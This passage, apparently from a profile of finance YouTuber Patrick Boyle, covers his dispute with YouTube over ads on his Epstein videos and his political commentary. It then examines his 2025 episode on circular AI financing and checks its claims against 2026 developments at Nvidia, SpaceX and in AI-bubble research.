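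YouTube could also have judged a subject too sensitive for advertisers and, separately, too sensitive to recommend widely. Views and ads would then fall together without either causing the other. PPC Land cites a 2022 academic study in support of Boyle's version but gives neither its authors nor its title, so readers cannot check whether it measured this.

Losing the ads may well have cut short two very good weeks for Boyle, but both videos still drew large audiences. By July 2026 the video on the FBI files had 2.1 million views, about half of them after the supposed flatline. Some came because of the dispute, as thousands of people watched after Boyle told his subscribers about it. The video on Epstein's money reached 4.7 million, although YouTube had refused to restore its ads.

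Boyle is more persuasive about other people's channels. He told Hidden Forces that someone with 5,000 or 10,000 subscribers who keeps losing ads over certain topics will learn to avoid them. Nobody can count the videos that go unmade for this reason. Other creators use "algospeak", code words such as "unalive" for "kill", to try to get past the filters. Boyle can ignore the pressure because he has sponsors, donors and a job, which small channels often lack.

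Another of his grievances was that scammers were using faked footage of him to promote investments on YouTube while the company was restricting his real videos. PPC Land reports that YouTube was slow to remove the fakes.

No source reports that YouTube restored the ads on either Epstein video. Boyle continued to cover the files, and on 9 February 2026 he released a 45-minute episode on the next batch, which contained about three million pages.

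### Articles, interviews and politics

Boyle writes occasional opinion pieces for the Financial Times and appears on financial television, according to his Hidden Forces biography. On other people's podcasts he often discusses subjects outside finance. On Hidden Forces in August 2024, he talked about that month's market turmoil, industrial policy, the regulation of social media and the backlash against immigration. In 2026 he went on Triggernometry, a British interview show. The show's announcement, *Ask Patrick Boyle a Question!*, listed the British economy, the government and the effects of the Iran war as planned topics.

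His own programme has moved the same way. Of the 15 episodes he released between 3 November 2025 and 9 February 2026, only one was mainly about trading, and it covered companies that raise money to buy Bitcoin. Three had Trump's name in the title. Others discussed Elon Musk's attempt to cut the federal budget, the sale of TikTok's American business and whether Europe could use its holdings of American government debt as a weapon.

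He is harsh about the Trump administration, and in his notes on TikTok he asks whether the platform is now "100% MAGA". But he criticizes both sides. In December 2025 he argued that carmakers had mistaken a political project, the electric car, for something customers wanted. In one of his popular videos, he presents Britain as a warning to the rest of the world.

Boyle's years of trading and teaching derivatives are good preparation for explaining how a Bitcoin company finances itself, but they don't make him an authority on FBI redactions or press freedom. His notes for the censorship episode contain a small mistake. They refer to the "Logan Paul 'Adpocalypse'", linking the advertisers' revolt against YouTube to a notorious video that Paul, an American YouTuber, filmed in a Japanese forest where people go to kill themselves. The revolt began in March 2017, when companies discovered their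 ads running beside extremist videos, and Paul didn't post his video until 31 December. YouTube was already tightening its rules by then, and the video led it to tighten them further. The mistake doesn't undo Boyle's argument, but he usually gets the order of events right when he discusses markets.

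## How he argues in a video: the 2025 episode on AI financing

In *Is AI's Circular Financing Inflating a Bubble?*, a 24-minute episode released on 26 October 2025, Boyle asks whether the companies at the centre of the AI boom have real customers or are mostly paying one another. He mixes figures, analogies and jokes, then spends several minutes arguing against himself.

### The deals

He starts with CoreWeave, which buys chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and rents out the computing power. When CoreWeave filed to go public in March 2025, its prospectus showed that Nvidia owned about 5% of it. Investors seemed lukewarm, so Nvidia offered to buy $250 million of the shares at $40 each. A Financial Times writer compared this to a snake eating its own tail. Boyle instead compares it to an extension cord plugged into itself, and says he has tried this and it won't power an appliance.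 He uses the joke to make the episode's main claim, that money going round a loop cannot replace money from outside.

Boyle then cites figures for the deals between AI companies and their suppliers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had agreed to buy $300 billion of cloud computing from Oracle and $10 billion of custom chips from Broadcom. Nvidia had pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $3 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which rents computing power from both.

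AMD, another chip maker, gave its customer OpenAI the right to buy 10% of the company at one cent a share, provided that OpenAI installed AMD's chips and AMD's share price reached certain targets. In the terms of Boyle's textbook, this is a call option with a strike price of one cent, so once the conditions are met, the right to buy each share is worth almost the full share price. Boyle borrows the columnist Matt Levine's explanation that news of a deal with OpenAI lifts the supplier's shares, and that the gain can pay OpenAI back for the chips.

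Boyle mostly jokes about Elon Musk's companies. He says Musk seems to think the way to build artificial general intelligence is to have his companies date each other. The jokes are based on facts, including that Musk's AI company, xAI, bought Twitter from him and that he wanted Tesla's shareholders to invest in xAI. A viewer learns that Musk was on several sides of these deals, but not whether the prices were fair.

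Boyle then compares the American companies to business groups in post-war Japan and South Korea. Japan's keiretsu were groups of companies, usually built around a bank or trading house, that held one another's shares. South Korea's chaebol were similar groups under family control. These ties secured supplies when capital was scarce, but they also hid risks and kept weak firms alive. After Japan's bubble burst in the 1990s, the shareholdings made bad bets very hard to unwind. Boyle admits that the American companies are not short of capital. The analogy explains how losses at one company could spread to the others, but it gives no reason to expect those losses.

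### What a loop does to the accounts

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer, who spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make.

| Step | Chip maker's cash | What the chip maker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a stake in the customer | −$10 billion | An investment of $10 billion |
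| Makes the chips | −$2.5 billion | Costs of $2.5 billion |
| Sells the chips | +$10 billion | Revenue of $10 billion |
| Result | −$2.5 billion | Gross profit of $7.5 billion |

The maker has reported a large profit, but it has less cash than before and a stake that may prove worthless. The proportions are realistic, as *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of a company filing, gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8%.

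With a margin that high, the maker profits if it can ever sell the stake for more than $2.5 billion. Its shareholders may be taking the bigger risk. If they value the company at 35 times its profits and expect it to earn the $7.5 billion every year, the deal adds about $260 billion to its market value, ignoring tax and overheads. But the sale may recur only if the maker invests again.

Supplier finance is an old practice, though, and often a sound one. General Motors set up a lending arm for car buyers in 1919. The arrangement works if the customer's own sales grow enough. If the chips in the example last five years, they must bring in at least $2 billion a year after running costs to recover their price. A supplier that funds a customer who earns that much has helped a real sale happen sooner. But Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to young telecom companies in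 the 1990s and took large losses when they failed.

### Slow revenue and heavy spending

Boyle relies mainly on figures to cast doubt on the customers' sales. He cites a McKinsey forecast of $5.2 trillion of spending on AI data centres by 2030 and an estimate from Bain, another consultancy, that AI companies would need $2 trillion of revenue a year to justify it. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $13 billion. The target is roughly 150 times as large, but it is for the whole industry, so comparing it with one company's sales exaggerates the problem. His figures on use are stronger evidence. OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly users, but only 5% of them paid, and McKinsey put the success rate of companies' AI pilot projects below 15%.

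He was also uneasy about debt. OpenAI had arranged a $4 billion credit line, which is unusual for a company that is losing money, because lenders like predictable earnings. Data-centre companies were borrowing against chips that might soon be obsolete, and the customers they served were also borrowing or relying on investors' money.

Boyle conveys the scale of the electricity needed by comparing it to the output of nuclear power stations. OpenAI had committed to 23 gigawatts of data centres, which would take the output of about 23 stations, and the most recent American reactor took more than a decade to build. He doesn't expect anyone to build 23 reactors, and mentions that some developers were installing gas turbines instead. He concludes that the power probably won't be ready on time, though the chips may be.

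His figures on chip rental support less than he suggests. Following the Financial Times, he says that a cluster of eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $200,000 five years earlier and had to earn about $4 an hour to break even. He then says that the average rent for an A100 has fallen from $2.40 an hour to $1.65. But those rents are per chip, and $200,000 spread over the 43,800 hours in five years is $4.57 an hour for the whole cluster, or 57 cents a chip. Even at $1.65, an owner recovers the hardware's price by renting it out a little over a third of the time, although power, staff and interest are extra. Only the lowest rent he quotes, 40 cents, is too low to cover the hardware.

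If the demand doesn't come, Boyle expects half-empty data centres, which he compares to unused fibre-optic cables and nineteenth-century railways to nowhere. Both are good precedents for investors losing money on a technology that succeeds. The comparison with fibre is too optimistic in one respect, because much of the spare cable came into use years later, and a chip's useful life of about five years is too short for such a delay.

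### His case against himself

Near the end, Boyle argues that the circular deals are big but not overwhelming. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that the OpenAI deal would account for about 13% of Nvidia's 2026 revenue. Nvidia would receive $35 billion for each gigawatt and might put $10 billion back into OpenAI, if OpenAI's sales kept pace. On those figures, Nvidia would be funding 29% of the purchase, an amount equal to less than 4% of its total revenue.

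Boyle also points out that the leading AI companies traded at about 35 times expected earnings, compared with 60 for internet companies in the late 1990s. This reassurance partly depends on the circular deals he has just questioned, which inflate earnings and so make shares look cheaper. But the OpenAI deal has only a modest effect. If Nvidia lost all the revenue from it and its profits fell in proportion, a multiple of 35 would rise to about 40.

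His last reassurance was that the biggest technology companies would have over $200 billion of cash left in 2026 after their investments, so they would not need to borrow heavily. He concluded that AI might be a bubble, but one with stronger companies and more cautious deals than earlier bubbles had. This conclusion is milder than a viewer would expect from most of the episode.

### A year later

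Demand for chips grew faster than a sceptic would have expected. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Boyle had said that Nvidia was "not $100 billion profitable", but its earnings of $2.70 per share come to about $65 billion in that quarter alone. The growth in revenue also suggests that the shortage of electricity had not stopped buyers, though some of the chips they bought may not be in use.

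The breakdown of sales is less comforting. According to secwatch.observer, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, and the growth rates imply that this was up about 70%. Sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses rose 195%, to $47.5 billion. The largest cloud companies can spend their own large profits, but the faster-growing group includes companies like CoreWeave, which are more likely to need a supplier's help. Nvidia had also raised its commitments to its own suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three years of supply at that quarter's costs, so a fall in demand would hurt Nvidia.

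Meanwhile the financing had become more like the loop Boyle described. Estrada (2026) reports in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO...* that Nvidia backed loans to AI start-ups that were buying its chips. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had reportedly asked in the spring how the company chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. A guarantee looks better at first than an investment because, in the example above, the chipmaker would start with $7.5 billion more cash instead of $2.5 billion less. But if the customer defaulted and the chips were worth nothing, the chipmaker would owe the full $10 billion and end up with $2.5 billion less cash, as it would with the investment.

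American regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting by then, but the inquiry is not yet evidence for Boyle's argument. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes an early-stage inquiry with an unclear focus that could end without charges. Nvidia also faced questions about how it reported sales in Singapore. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen 40% in a month, but a scandal over the chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes it hard to tell how much of the fall was about AI demand.

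Of Boyle's claims in the episode, his reassurance about debt has held up least well. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, estimates that AI-related bond sales exceeded $680 billion. It finds that large companies' money and borrowing now fund the boom more than venture capital does, and that a retreat would therefore do more damage to the wider economy.

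Boyle said the loop needed outside money, and it arrived in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by going public. But that money came from investors. Only revenue from customers can show that the spending pays, and the evidence for that is weaker. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, who found no financial benefit from AI for American companies outside the technology industry.

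### How likely is a bubble?

The most quoted estimate, a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026, comes from a study by economists at London Business School, where Boyle took his master's degree, and the University of Cambridge. Wilkins (2026) describes the method in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The researchers ran about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* through a language model, which scored the 468,000 or so that discussed financial markets for signs of speculation. They then used the scores in three statistical models to estimate the probability of a bubble. Their estimate for the period before the dot-com crash was 94%.

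The two other methods gave about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). None of the figures is the probability of an imminent crash. London Business School's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), therefore went well beyond the study by telling business leaders to prepare for one.

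A gap between 40% and 97% means the result depends heavily on which model is used. The index also measures press coverage rather than company earnings. The researchers themselves found that the press "cries wolf", and Huxiu counted 58 warnings about AI from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, against fewer than ten in the previous decade. The study is reasonable evidence that the mood resembles past bubbles, but it cannot show whether the customers will pay.

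A bust might also be narrower than the word "bubble" implies. In *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit*, Mallaby and Patterson see a risk of an OpenAI bubble rather than a broad one. The history Huxiu gives fits this view. Funding for computer vision companies, for example, once fell 67%, but total private investment in AI has never halved for long because investors moved on to the next idea.

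Even a correct warning of a crash is hard to act on. *AI Bubble*, a framework for investors from the Chinese business school CEIBS, notes that the fund manager Julian Robertson saw the dot-com bubble coming but closed his fund just before it burst. Boyle, who bought a technology fund near the top of that boom, does not say in the October episode when a crash might come.

### SpaceX and the later videos

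Boyle's tone had hardened by November 2025, when he asked whether OpenAI expected a government bailout. Metacast's *Does OpenAI expect a Government Bailout?* (2025) puts the company's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion, more than 100 times the revenue Boyle had quoted in October.

He then turned to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his notes for a March 2026 episode, Boyle accused Musk of folding a "money-burning AI startup" into SpaceX to justify a valuation of $1.75 trillion. He called the plan for data centres in orbit an engineering absurdity. In May he released "The Most Unprofitable IPO in Wall Street History" and told Prof G Media that SpaceX was more a science experiment than a business.

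Boyle had plenty of material in the prospectus. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. The target valuation was about 94 times that revenue. In the AI business's favour, Anthropic had committed to pay $15 billion a year for SpaceX's computing power, according to Tech Brew. That equals 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, but the deal also made SpaceX dependent on another AI company's ability to pay.

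Investors bought the shares anyway, and the price rose from $135 to $160.75 on 12 June, the first day of trading, valuing SpaceX at $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Boyle had already objected to the small number of shares on sale and to the rules that would bring SpaceX into a major index unusually fast, both of which could push up the price. Funds that track an index must buy its members at any price, and their buying moves the price more when few shares are available. He returned to both points on Hidden Forces after the sale. The first-day gain therefore doesn't refute him, but it would take a later fall in the price, or continued losses, to prove him right.

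His view of the economics changed less than his tone. In October he had reassured viewers about the large, profitable companies but had already called OpenAI a money furnace. OpenAI and SpaceX were easier to criticize than Nvidia. When Nvidia ran into trouble in November 2026, Boyle made one episode about risks the company had failed to mention, including alleged chip smuggling. In another he asked whether investors valued Huang for his leadership or for political protection.

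Boyle's view of AI's effect on jobs shifted. In October 2025 he said the data showed no clear link between AI and employment, apart from declines among freelance designers, copywriters and some junior programmers. Five weeks later, in the episode "AI and the Death of the Career Ladder", he argued that automation was hollowing out entry-level work.

### Doubts about returns, doubts about the technology

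Boyle says many viewers think he is against AI because he mocks Silicon Valley's sillier claims. In the October episode, he praises Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on proteins and says AI has plenty of good uses. An August 2024 episode covered companies that sold the work of badly paid people as AI. He objected to the false claims, and his notes say industry had used real AI for decades.

His main doubt is about who will profit. If several companies can build similar models, competition will push prices down, and the businesses that use AI may gain more than those that make it. He cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that alarmed investors in early 2025 with a cheap model. On this argument, AI could transform the economy and still be a bad investment. AI models have improved greatly since then, which doesn't resolve his doubt about profits but has dated his jokes about how much of their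 output is "slop". Apollo's finding complicates both sides' arguments, since it suggests that most of the businesses using AI had not yet benefited either.

Boyle has no documented position on AI safety or on whether AI could threaten human survival. In the October episode, he mostly describes financial dangers, but he also describes pollution from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre in Memphis.
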